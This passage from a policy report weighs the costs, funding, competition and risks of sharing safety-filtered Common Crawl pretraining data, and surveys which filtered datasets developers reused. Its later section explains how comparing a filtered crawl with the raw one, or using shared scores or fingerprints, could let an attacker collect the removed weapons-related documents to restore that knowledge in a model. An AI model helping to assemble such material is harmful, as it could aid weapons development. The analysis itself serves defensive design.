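The marginal cost of sharing a crawl isn't always negligible either. Li and colleagues built a pool of 240 trillion tokens from every Common Crawl archive before 2023, which takes up 370 terabytes compressed. At $0.07 per gigabyte, sending one copy over the internet would cost about $26,000, almost as much as the $27,000 a developer would spend to score 15 trillion tokens with a small encoder. To reduce this cost, developers would need to work in the same Amazon region as the data, where transfers are free, or download only the documents they want.

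### Filtering early and filtering late

A developer working alone can run the safety filter last, after removing duplicates and choosing the best text, and score only the text it plans to use. A shared filter usually has to run earlier because developers keep different parts of the crawl. Li and colleagues' final training set contained only about 1.4% of the documents in their pool, and a developer with different quality rules would have kept a different selection.

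Suppose that an organisation scores the whole 240-trillion-token pool with an encoder as fast as FineWeb-Edu's, which needs 400 H100-hours per trillion tokens. The job would take

240 × 400 = 96,000 H100-hours,

and cost about $430,000 at $4.50 an hour. A developer who filters last and wants 15 trillion tokens would need 15 × 400 = 6,000 H100-hours. Sixteen such developers working separately would use 96,000 hours between them, exactly as much as the shared job. Sharing saves scoring compute only if more than 16 developers use the result.

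If the pool contains P tokens and each developer would otherwise score D tokens, sharing breaks even at P / D developers. The classifier's speed doesn't affect this number, because a slower classifier raises both costs by the same factor.

This calculation assumes that every developer uses the same classifier, needs the scores once and takes all 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. It also assumes that the shared filter scores every document separately. Changing these assumptions can greatly change the result.

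| Assumption | Shared scoring, H100-hours | Saving per developer, H100-hours | Sharing saves compute from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, developers keep 15 trillion tokens | 96,000 | 6,000 | the 17th developer |
| Developers keep 4.51 trillion, like Olmo 3 | 96,000 | 1,800 | the 54th |
| Only 76.1% of the 15 trillion comes from Common Crawl | 96,000 | 4,570 | the 22nd |
| Exact copies scored only once | 21,500 | 6,000 | the 4th |
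| Pool already cleaned to 24 trillion tokens | 9,600 | 6,000 | the 2nd |

The figure for exact copies is based on *CuraWeb*, which reduced its crawl from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing them. A classifier gives identical documents the same score, so a shared filter can score one copy and apply the result to the rest. Developers don't have to agree on which copies to keep for this to work. The estimate assumes that Li and colleagues' pool contains a similar share of copies and that the copies are about as long as other documents.

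A cleaned pool like Essential AI's makes sharing worthwhile even if only two developers share, but both have to accept someone else's rules for removing spam and duplicates. These rules affect how good a model trained on the data is, as the FineWeb team found when removing duplicates.

Developers could also share a central service that scores documents on demand. It would store every score and run the classifier only when a developer requested a score for a new document. This would avoid scoring text that no developer wanted, and the total compute could never exceed what developers would use if they filtered separately. But developers would have to extract the text in the same way, and the service's operator would see which documents each of them was choosing.

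New crawls add a running cost. The crawl described in Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) contains 2.17 billion pages, 587.2 million of them from new addresses. At 1,000 tokens per page, scoring a crawl of this size every month would take about 10,400 H100-hours a year and cost $47,000.

### Sharing the tests as well

Sharing saves more compute on testing, because the compute a test needs doesn't depend on the size of the crawl. The smallest useful safety test, comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model, takes about 31,000 GPU-hours for models like those O'Brien and colleagues trained. Two developers who rely on the same test instead of each running their own save about 31,000 GPU-hours in total.

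The same holds for choosing a filter. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments to compare ways of building a training set. Each of their standard training runs takes between 26 and 7,300 H100-hours, depending on model size and the amount of text. Even at the smallest size, the 416 experiments would have taken about 10,800 H100-hours, more than it takes to score 15 trillion tokens. They were looking for useful text rather than dangerous text, so choosing a safety filter might take fewer experiments, but with larger models.

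Let V be the cost of choosing and testing a filter once, and c the cost to each developer of checking someone else's. With the whole pool and 15 trillion tokens per developer, the break-even number is

(96,000 + V) / (6,000 + V − c).

The table uses 31,000 hours for the safety test, except in the last row, which uses the 80,000 hours that Penedo and colleagues report for the experiments behind FineWeb. A safety filter would probably need fewer hours than that.

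| What developers share | Shared cost, H100-hours | Saving per developer, H100-hours | Sharing saves compute from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring and the safety test, and nobody repeats the test | 127,000 | 37,000 | the 4th developer |
| The same, but each trains an unfiltered model for comparison | 127,000 | 21,400 | the 6th |
| The same, but each repeats the whole test | 127,000 | 6,000 | the 22nd |
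| Scoring and 80,000 hours of experiments, and nobody repeats them | 176,000 | 86,000 | the 3rd |

If developers trust the shared test, four are enough to make sharing worthwhile. If they all repeat it, sharing takes more developers to be worthwhile than it would if scoring were the only cost, because someone has paid for an extra test that nobody relies on.

Developers have good reasons not to rely entirely on a shared test, because their models may be larger than the ones tested and they may add academic papers that restore what the filter removed. They can ask their own finished model the same exam questions and compare its score with the published results. This requires no extra training, but it is less informative than a direct comparison because a stronger model might score higher even if the filter worked equally well.

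Staff time can matter more than any of this. If an engineer whose full cost is $300,000 a year needs a month to check and adapt the shared crawl, that costs $25,000, nearly all of the $27,000 saved on scoring. But having two engineers spend six months building a filter would cost $300,000. Developers who would otherwise have to build a filter therefore have much more to gain from the shared crawl than those who already have one.

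### How much the saving matters to different developers

Developers with large corpora save the most money by sharing, but sharing makes a bigger difference to those with small budgets. The table compares the cost of training with the costs of scoring a developer's own text and running the 31,000-hour safety test.

| Training run | Training cost | Scoring its own text | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
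| University group: 6.9 billion parameters, 276 billion tokens | $33,000 | $500 (1.5% of training) | $140,000 (4.2 times training) |
| Open-weight developer: 6.9 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $1.8 million | $27,000 (1.5%) | $140,000 (8%) |
| Frontier laboratory: 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $28 million | $27,000 (0.1%) | $140,000 (0.5%) |

The university's run is the largest of the standard sizes that Li and colleagues offer to researchers with limited computing power. The open-weight figure comes from scaling up that run's training time. The bottom row stands in for a frontier laboratory, whose real training runs probably cost more.

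The combined saving of $167,000 is only about 0.6% of the laboratory's training cost, so the laboratory would gladly give it up to keep control over its own filter. The university group would save only $500 on scoring because it needs so little text, but it could never afford the safety test by itself. An open-weight developer is probably the best customer for a shared filtered crawl, because the saving is a noticeable part of its budget and it can't screen users' requests after publishing a model.

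### Who would pay

The developers who would benefit most from a shared crawl generally have little money to spare. Developers also have an incentive to free-ride, meaning to use the crawl without helping to pay for it. Scoring the whole pool and testing the filter once would cost about $570,000, while each developer would save at most $167,000, so none would pay the full cost just to save money. Four developers could split the cost and all come out ahead, but each would save more if the others paid.

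A developer that is going to filter anyway might solve this problem without an agreement. If it started from a cleaned pool of 24 trillion tokens, scoring the whole pool instead of its own 15 trillion would take only 3,600 more H100-hours, or about $16,000. Storing the result would cost around $1,600 a month at Amazon's standard price, assuming it took up as much space per token as FineWeb. The developer might accept these costs for the sake of its reputation, or because other people would find mistakes in the filter. Hugging Face and Essential AI published their datasets without first getting rivals to share the cost.

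Common Crawl depended for years on one donor, its founder Gil Elbaz, who had sold an advertising company to Google in 2003. He gave about $4 million through his family's foundation from 2007 to 2022. The only other contribution in that period was $155,000 from Microsoft.

This changed in 2023. Commoncrawl Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for that year, lists donations of $250,000 each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and $100,000 from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A copy of the 2024 return published by Siviq, a website that collects nonprofits' filings, shows the same amounts from Anthropic and OpenAI, plus a new $250,000 donation from the Schmidt Foundation. The totals below come from Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a profile based on the same filings.

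| Year | Revenue | Spending | From Elbaz's foundation | From Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $451,000 | $170,000 | nearly all | none |
| 2023 | $1.30 million | $600,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2024 | $1.47 million | $1.33 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Common Crawl's spending rose almost eightfold in two years as it hired staff. It had about 18 people in 2026, and Elbaz's foundation was still its main funder.

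In November 2025, after The Atlantic questioned its independence, Common Crawl described donations from AI companies and other organisations as a "small fraction" of its operating needs. That is hard to reconcile with the filings, which show that Anthropic and OpenAI alone supplied 34% of its revenue in 2024. Common Crawl may have been counting the free storage it gets from Amazon as an operating need. At the standard price, storing the archive would cost $2.9 million a year, more than twice what Common Crawl spent in 2024. With that included, the two companies' donations covered about 12% of the total. It would also help explain why, according to PPC Land, Skrenta told The Atlantic that running Common Crawl costs "millions of dollars".

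A $570,000 filtering project equals 43% of what Common Crawl spent in 2024, so the project would probably need new donors. Scoring a cleaned pool of 24 trillion tokens would cost about $43,000, which a single donor could cover. The organisation would also need money every year to score new crawls, check the classifier and handle complaints. Publishers already ask Common Crawl to remove their articles, and they would presumably send similar requests to anyone who republished its text.

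AI companies sometimes pay for things their rivals also use. In April, the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which supports widely used free software, announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic. In March, a column in The Register, quoted in Tux Machines' *Monopoly Boosting at Linux Foundation, Freedom Advocacy by Document Foundation* (2026), reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had given $12.5 million to open-source organisations. That is more than 20 times the cost of the $570,000 project.

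The Register's columnist argued that one-off donations are no way to fund anything valuable and that open-source projects should charge for access. But charging for a filtered crawl would discourage developers from using the safer version, because the unfiltered one is free.

### Competition between developers

These donations went to software the companies already depend on, so they had a direct interest in keeping it reliable. Training data is different because companies compete over it. Mozilla writes that competitive pressure and legal risk have made it almost unheard of for developers to share their pretraining datasets, or even describe them. For example, the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma have published those models' parameters but not their training sets.

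A company that finds a better quality filter has good reason to keep it secret. In Li and colleagues' experiments, changes to the quality filter moved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, the broad exam, from 35% to 44%. Publishing training text also carries legal risk, because it makes claims like those of the New York Times easier to support. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper pointed out that Common Crawl contained at least 16 million records from its websites.

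A company would reveal less by publishing a safety filter than a quality filter, because a classifier for weapons knowledge doesn't show how the company chooses the rest of its text. It might also want competitors to use the classifier, since a disaster involving any company's model could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. Sharing safety work has some precedent in ROOST, a nonprofit project that Common Crawl supports. ROOST aims to give developers of all sizes access to safety tools, which are often expensive or controlled by a few large companies.

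Competition also affects whether companies filter. A company that removes useful biology from its training data may lose scientific customers to a rival that keeps it, while the benefit of a safer model goes mostly to the public. A shared filtered crawl would make filtering cheaper, but it wouldn't remove this disadvantage. Companies could avoid the disadvantage by all agreeing to use the filtered crawl, but each would then be tempted to go back to the unfiltered one.

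## Which filtered crawls developers have actually reused

Competition hasn't stopped all sharing of training text. Developers have been able to download filtered versions of Common Crawl since C4 appeared in 2019, and many have trained on them. Their choices of version, and the reasons for those choices, give some indication of whether they would also use one filtered for safety.

### Who trained on the public datasets

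Google built C4 to train T5, an early language model. Other dataset makers then added it to larger collections, including the one the company Zyphra describes in *Zyda* (2024) and Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Anyone who trained on these collections used some text that Google had screened with its list of obscenities, whether or not they wanted that filter.

The developers of the Falcon models built RefinedWeb, a dataset of about 5 trillion tokens, but published only about 600 billion of them. Researchers were still using it in 2026. *The Magic Correlations* (2026), which studies how the choice of pretraining text affects a model after further tuning, compares RefinedWeb with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, pairing each with three different proportions of code. A well-known dataset can be more useful than a new one for this kind of comparison.

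DCLM-Baseline is Li and colleagues' final training set. Together with FineWeb-Edu, it supplied two thirds of the training tokens for the text encoder in *UltraBERT* (2026). UltraBERT's developers counted 756 billion unique tokens in DCLM-Baseline, about a fifth of its published size, so they probably started from an already deduplicated copy.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used the same two datasets for a model whose training anyone can check step by step. Checking a step means repeating it on exactly the same text, so they had to publish all their training data. They relied on the dataset makers' quality filtering and did not filter the text again.

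NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC is a newer and larger dataset. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) used about 4.28 trillion tokens from it, excluding the part written by language models. Its developers liked that NVIDIA had sorted the documents into five quality levels, because this let them change the balance between quality and variety during training.

*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a family of Hebrew models whose developers mixed in 25% English text so that the models would not forget what they had learned in English. For English, they used only Nemotron-CC in the model they built from an NVIDIA model, because NVIDIA had trained the original on it. They used equal amounts of Nemotron-CC and FineWeb-Edu for a 24-billion-parameter model. For their smallest model they used SlimPajama, an older public dataset, because NVIDIA had not yet released Nemotron-CC.

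*NeoMME* (2026) drew on 58 text datasets for a model that handles both text and images. It gave FineWeb-Edu about 17% of the text sampling weight and a later version of Nemotron-CC about 7%.

| Dataset | Original purpose | Some later uses |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Training Google's T5 | Part of Dolma and of Zyphra's dataset in *Zyda* |
| RefinedWeb | Training the Falcon models | *The Magic Correlations* |
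| FineWeb-Edu | Public dataset from Hugging Face | *UltraBERT*, Donaghy and colleagues, *NeoMME*, *Dicta-LM 3.0* |
| DCLM | Research on choosing training data | *UltraBERT*, Donaghy and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues |
| Nemotron-CC | Long training runs at NVIDIA | *daVinci-LLM*, *Dicta-LM 3.0*, *NeoMME* |

These developers chose datasets for their quality, size and convenience. Their choices show that many teams will accept someone else's filtering, which is encouraging for a shared filtered crawl. But they also suggest that a safety-filtered crawl would have to match the quality of the best crawl without safety filtering before these developers would switch.

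### Why NVIDIA filtered the crawl again

NVIDIA chose not to reuse DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nemotron-CC* that both datasets leave out about 90% of the text, and that about 80% of what remains is near-copies. They estimate that DCLM contains 1 trillion unique tokens and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion. Training on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 15 passes through DCLM or 75 through FineWeb-Edu. Earlier research they cite found diminishing returns after about four passes.

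To build Nemotron-CC, its developers went back to 99 crawls and filtered them less strictly. For example, they stopped applying the usual simple rules to documents that their classifiers rated highly, after finding that those rules removed 18% of the high-quality text. This gave them 4.4 trillion unique tokens, to which they added 1.9 trillion tokens of web pages rephrased by a language model. After a trillion tokens of training, models with 8 billion parameters scored 53.4% on MMLU when most of the text came from DCLM and 53.0% when most came from Nemotron-CC, but Nemotron-CC has four times as much unique text for longer runs.

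Yet the team reused parts of both projects. They took the 460,000 web pages that Hugging Face had collected to train its educational classifier and had two other language models re-rate them. They also used DCLM's fastText classifier as one of their three quality classifiers. A large developer may turn down a finished dataset but still want the classifiers and training examples behind it.

NVIDIA continues to build on this work. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) groups web text by Nemotron-CC's quality levels, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and rephrased web pages made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or about 9 trillion in all. The developers also used FinePDFs, a public collection of text from PDFs that *NeoMME* uses too. If developers are converging on one public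 collection of PDFs, someone could filter that collection in addition to Common Crawl.

### From Common Crawl to the Deep Ignorance models

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* owe a lot to other people's work on the same text:

1. Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl's archives and selected DCLM, about 3.8 trillion tokens, for quality.
2. Zyphra removed near-copies from DCLM and published the result.
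3. O'Brien and colleagues took about 500 billion tokens of Zyphra's version for the main part of training, and another 25 billion tokens of DCLM for the final phase.
4. They then ran their own filter for weapons-related biology and trained models on what was left.

Zyphra describes the second step in *Zyda-2* (2024), its paper on a larger dataset that combines DCLM with FineWeb-Edu and two others. Its researchers compared fingerprints to find near-copies, as the FineWeb team had. Like NVIDIA, they found that about 80% of DCLM consisted of duplicates.

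O'Brien and colleagues therefore did not have to extract text from web pages, select it for quality or remove duplicates. Their safety filter had to check only about 1/480 as much text as Li and colleagues' original pool contained, partly because others had already cleaned the text and partly because the project needed only half a trillion tokens. Each team published its work for its own reasons and the next team used it, without anyone having to coordinate them.

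The safety filter was applied last, though, so anyone who downloads DCLM or Zyphra's version still gets the weapons-related documents. Donaghy and colleagues published their model a year after O'Brien and colleagues had released their filtering code, but they used DCLM unchanged. Probably the best argument for putting a safety filter into a popular dataset is that developers who do not filter again would benefit without having to decide anything, just as C4's users got data already filtered with Google's list of obscenities.

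Developers who reused a filtered crawl would also get its filter's mistakes. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl and counted how many sentences naming particular people each one removed. The obscenity list that Google used removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. They conclude that filtering affects women most, but this depends on the filter. One quality classifier removed 44.6% of the sentences naming Western men and 33.1% of those naming Western women. An organisation that supplied one filtered crawl to everyone would spread any bias in its filter to many models.

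### Datasets filtered for safety

WanJuan-CC is the best-known attempt to publish a "safe" version of Common Crawl. Qiu and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, started with about 68 billion English documents from 90 crawls. After removing badly formatted text and near-copies, they applied four safety filters:

- a list of about 13 million unsafe web domains
- a list of 36,289 unsafe words, which they kept conservative to avoid deleting too much
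- a classifier for toxic language, which they trained on online comments labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and similar faults
- a classifier for pornography, which they trained on pages from known pornographic sites and an equal number of other pages

They also replaced personal details such as phone numbers and passport numbers with placeholders. This left 2.22 trillion tokens of what they call safe data. Two more classifiers, for advertising and badly written text, cut this to 1 trillion tokens.

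None of these filters targets weapons knowledge. Qiu and colleagues wanted to stop models from being offensive or revealing private information, and they describe their dataset as the first public one to address toxicity, pornography and personal details together.

WanJuan-CC's developers published only 100 billion tokens, less than 5% of the safe text, and there is little sign that developers elsewhere trained on it. Some accounts confuse it with WanJuan, an earlier dataset. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports that the same laboratory trained its InternLM model on WanJuan. The small size of the WanJuan-CC release may explain the lack of interest better than its safety filters do, since 100 billion tokens is too few for most purposes. *UltraBERT*, for instance, used 882 billion tokens from DCLM alone. But RefinedWeb's developers also published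 only part of their dataset, and others did use it.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) hoped that the safety classifier they built for *Safety Pretraining* would become a "de-facto standard" for later datasets. To train it, they had a version of GPT-4 rate web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and briefly explain each rating. The pages came from the same sample that Hugging Face had used for its educational classifier, so at least three teams have now labelled those pages for different purposes.

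They then scored 600 billion tokens with two classifiers, a small encoder trained on 10,000 of the labelled examples and a 7-billion-parameter language model given written instructions. They kept the higher of the two scores for each document. This catches more harmful text, but a mistake by either classifier is enough to flag a harmless page.

Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite much of the harmful text instead of simply deleting it. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They published about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text as SafeWeb. They also turned the most harmful pages, those scoring 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and published these as RefuseWeb.

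SafeLM is a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers changed its training data in several ways and added a method for steering its answers away from text it had learned to label as harmful. With all these changes, attackers got harmful responses 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary model. The improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone, because the researchers changed so much else.

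Other researchers have cited and tested this work more than they have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues experimented on its models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it as a success of data filtering, but also as a case where filtering for a tendency, such as toxicity, did not produce safeguards that last when someone modifies the model. A developer worried about weapons would have little reason to adopt it. Rewriting a dangerous protocol to explain its risks may also leave the protocol's facts in place, since the rewriting is meant to preserve information.

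The low uptake of these two datasets is therefore weak evidence about demand for a crawl without weapons knowledge. Neither dataset excluded that knowledge, so neither offered several trillion tokens of high-quality web text with the dangerous content removed.

### What large developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see how developers filter harmful text. For ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no description of such a filter. They conclude that newer reports tend to reveal less than those from a few years ago. Their search terms included "toxic", "bias" and "hate" but nothing about weapons, so the survey is a better guide to toxicity filters than to the filters this report covers.

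OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filter for its open-weight models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) briefly describes the filter, which used OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that detects harmful text, along with other safety classifiers.

OpenAI must have run GPT-4o's filters on new text, because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and the open-weight models know about events up to June 2024. OpenAI built the filters once and used them again, but only within the company, so it did not have to trust anyone else or reveal how they worked.

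It is also unclear how much the filter helped. OpenAI trained the larger open-weight model further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, and reported that it still did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. That result applies to the finished model and doesn't isolate the filter's effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites Wallace and colleagues as finding the filtering ineffective. If so, reusing the filter saved OpenAI some work but repeated the filter's weaknesses, which a fresh test on the new model might have revealed earlier.

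Other companies have published less. Google writes in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that it did "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for its open-weight model. The report lists the kinds of content Google wants its models to avoid, such as sexual material and instructions for harmful activities, but doesn't state how much text Google removed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens by broad categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. DeepSeek largely kept the processing it had used for its previous model, one of the ten for which Stranisci and Hardmeier found no harm filter.

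Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a web corpus that the company built for its open-weight Beam model from Common Crawl and other organisations' crawls. The finished training data came to 23.8 trillion tokens. The company filtered for sexual content and personal information, and left filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. It relies instead on training the finished model to refuse harmful requests, and reports that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of them. Users can train such refusals out of an open-weight model, so Reflection AI seems like a developer that a shared filter might help.

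NVIDIA names many of its datasets and publishes a good deal of the text, but the pretraining data section of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes filters for quality, not for dangerous knowledge. The developers of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* also processed Common Crawl themselves, up to October 2025, but used Hugging Face's datatrove software. This again suggests that larger developers would rather reuse tools than finished text.

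Rathi and Radford write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories use some basic filtering for safety. They may well be right, but outsiders have no good way to compare the filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that model cards often omit both how much data the developer removed and how much computing this took. A developer who wanted to adopt the best existing filter could not identify it from these documents.

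### Old datasets and new crawls

Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) criticises AI developers for relying on popular filtered versions of Common Crawl whose makers used simplistic methods, often aimed at removing pornography or leftover menu text. It recommends that developers create or fund organisations dedicated to filtering Common Crawl and keeping the filters up to date.

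Popular datasets stay in use for a long time. DCLM contains no pages collected after 2022, yet *UltraBERT* and Donaghy and colleagues both used it for training in 2026. C4 is seven years old, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* still used it as one of three tests of how well a model predicts text. An old dataset has a small safety advantage because it can't contain dangerous research that came out later. But a developer who wants a model to know about recent events has to add newer text, and the filtering already done on the old dataset doesn't cover it.

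A shared filtered crawl would need someone to process new crawls for as long as developers used it. Common Crawl leaves harmful pages in its own archive, but it is willing to host other people's filtered versions, as it does with NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. A group that made a safety-filtered version could ask for the same arrangement without having to persuade Common Crawl to change its policy.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto) offers a different reason not to adopt filtered datasets. The researchers made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample if trained for long enough. Even adding documents with their words in random order often did no lasting harm,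 and sometimes helped.

For larger samples, the unfiltered text needed more training to catch up. A billion-parameter model had to go through a 670-million-token sample about once, a 2-billion-token sample about three times, and a 10-billion-token sample about ten times. The researchers extended this trend to the full 240-trillion-token pool and predicted that unfiltered text would overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb's method at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The pool is 24,000 times bigger than the largest sample they tested, so the prediction could easily be wrong. They also did not test mixture-of-experts models, which many large developers now use.

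The experiments tested quality filters and measured how well models predict ordinary text. If their conclusion holds, developers with enough computing power would have less reason to use datasets like DCLM, but at least as much reason to remove weapons knowledge, and possibly more. A quality filter that discards 90% of the web presumably discards some dangerous documents too, and a large model trained on everything could learn from even the badly written ones.

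Scoring all 240 trillion tokens with an encoder like FineWeb-Edu's would take about one twenty-millionth of the computation of a 10³⁰-FLOP training run.

### Sharing a model and keeping the data

The members of Project Tapestry are trying to build a model together without pooling all their training text. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched the project in Paris in May 2026 with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as its chief science adviser. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated parameters to the others, who merge them with their own. Participants can then adapt the common model to their own languages and laws.

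The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* gives the first results, from September 2026. Organisations in India and Australia trained and tuned models at four sites, including one in the United States, and exchanged parameters but not training data. Halving the number of times the sites merged their parameters made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had faster equipment and finished its data first, so it merged only a couple of updates from the Australian one. These were small trials, and the project doesn't plan a large-scale model until summer 2027 at the earliest.

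Common Crawl joined the project in July, offering its experience with web data and language communities around the world (Common Crawl, 2026). Its announcement does not mention filtering for dangerous knowledge.

Tapestry could bring together data that no shared crawl would include, such as government records and private collections. But it would make central safety filtering harder, because nobody can filter text they are not allowed to see. Each site would have to run a filter itself, and the others would have to trust that it had done so or test the merged model for knowledge the filter should have removed. If one site skipped the filter, that knowledge could enter the merged model through the site's parameters.

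The project lets participants contribute text to a common core, which the organisers could filter in the usual way. For private data, the organisers could send the same classifier to every site. At present they ask participants to describe each dataset's origin, licence, quality and permitted uses, and to say whether it contains personal information, but not whether it contains dangerous content.

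## Sharing text, labels or classifiers, and the risks of each

Sending the same classifier to every Tapestry site would share a filter without sharing any text. An organisation could instead publish a crawl with the dangerous text deleted, danger labels for the full crawl, or a list of terms or documents to remove. These options differ in how much work they would save developers and how much they would help a person looking for dangerous text.

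### What developers would receive

| What the organisation shares | Work left to the developer | Own threshold? | Use on private data | Use on new crawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with documents or passages deleted | Checking it | No | None | None until the next release |
| Danger scores for the full text | Matching scores to its own copy, then deleting | Yes | None | None until the next release |
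| A trained classifier | Running it and checking its mistakes | Yes | Good, if the text resembles the training examples | Good, until the web changes |
| A blocklist | Searching the text and reviewing what it flags | Only by requiring more or fewer terms | Good, in the same language | Good, until new terms appear |
| A list of document fingerprints | Computing fingerprints and looking for matches | No, unless the list includes scores | Finds only copies of listed documents | Finds only pages that have hardly changed |

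A developer can train immediately on text from which the flagged documents have been deleted, but has to accept someone else's threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of annealing documents it removed fell from 4.96% to 2.02%. A developer who received only the version filtered at 0.0105 and wanted the one filtered at 0.5 would have to recover the missing documents from the original text.

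Labels let users choose their own threshold, and they take up little space. An identifier and a score for one document fit into about 17 bytes, so labels for Olmo 3's 9.7 billion cleaned documents would take up about 165 gigabytes, roughly 1/220 of the size of the text. Transferring a copy out of Amazon's cloud would cost about $15. Essential AI has published labels for subject and quality, and Common Crawl distributes labels from IBM. But labels cover only the documents that somebody has scored.

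A developer can run a shared classifier on any text, including text it isn't allowed to show to anyone else. The developer has to pay for the computing, about $27,000 for 15 trillion tokens with a small encoder, and needs to know what kinds of text the classifier learned not to flag. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove only biology, so they used WMDP's texts on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep. A developer who used their classifier as a general weapons filter would be using one trained to keep text about hacking.

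Blocklists are easy to reuse but less precise on unfamiliar text. On WMDP's documents, 58% of what O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged was unwanted. That share fell to 44% when they added web pages to the test.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document's contents. The simplest kind changes completely if one character changes. According to a note on Common Crawl's *Opening the Gates to Online Safety* (2025), the crawler cut off pages at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and now allows 5, so the same long page can have different fingerprints in an old crawl and a new one. The fingerprints that the FineWeb team used to find near-copies tolerate small changes, but they wouldn't match a page that gives the same facts in other words.

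### Finding the deleted text by comparison

The raw crawl is public, so anyone with a filtered copy can list the documents that appear only in the original. If the filter cut single passages, comparing the two copies shows exactly which sentences it removed. Sharing scores reveals even more, because a person can sort the documents by score and read the highest-scoring ones first. Anyone who pays to run a shared classifier over the crawl can get the same scores. A list of fingerprints also exposes the flagged documents, since anyone can compute fingerprints for public pages and look for matches.

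Nobody appears to have measured how much this would help an attacker, but the figures for existing filters allow a rough estimate. If a filter has recall r and removes a share s of all documents, dangerous documents are

r / s

times as common in the removed text as in the whole corpus. For O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, with a recall of 98% and 8.42% of documents removed, this is about 12 times. For their two-stage filter at the 0.5 threshold it is at most 106 times. If one document in a thousand is dangerous, a much better filter with a precision of 90% would make them 900 times as common. A careless filter removes so much harmless biology that the dangerous documents remain fairly well hidden, so improving the filter also makes comparison more useful to an attacker.

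Other cleaning steps can also hide which documents were removed as dangerous. Olmo 3's developers reduced 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion for reasons unrelated to weapons. If they had also run a safety filter, comparing the result with the raw crawl would have turned up about 243 billion missing documents, mostly spam and copies. This protection fails if someone publishes the same corpus without the safety filter, or the code for the other steps. A safety-filtered version of a popular dataset such as DCLM would reach many developers, but the removed documents would be easy to find by comparing it with the original, which is public.

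An attacker could use the list to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding training text to be the hardest part of such an attack, and they add that truly dangerous documents may be much harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, however, calls it unclear how much the need for data would hold attackers back. If it does, a shared crawl has a particular weakness, because a single collection of removed documents could help restore the missing knowledge to every model trained on that crawl.

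O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtering method, and their run would cost about $13,000 at the prices used earlier. An attacker who compared two versions of a crawl filtered in the same way would therefore save only about that much, plus the cost of making the training examples and some skilled work. The saving would be far larger if specialists had spent years deciding which documents matter most, because an attacker couldn't easily reproduce their judgement.

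Listing the text in one place could do harm even though it is already on the web. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that collecting sensitive information in one dataset would itself make attackers more capable. They therefore wrote their test questions about knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms one component of it.

O'Brien has also become less comfortable with arguments of this kind. He now thinks he was mistaken to suggest in 2025 that a model would add little for an attacker with search tools. He says that he knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments. Better agents make scattered information more dangerous, but they could also find much of the material themselves, so an attacker would have less need for a ready-made list.

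### Withholding the list and registering its users

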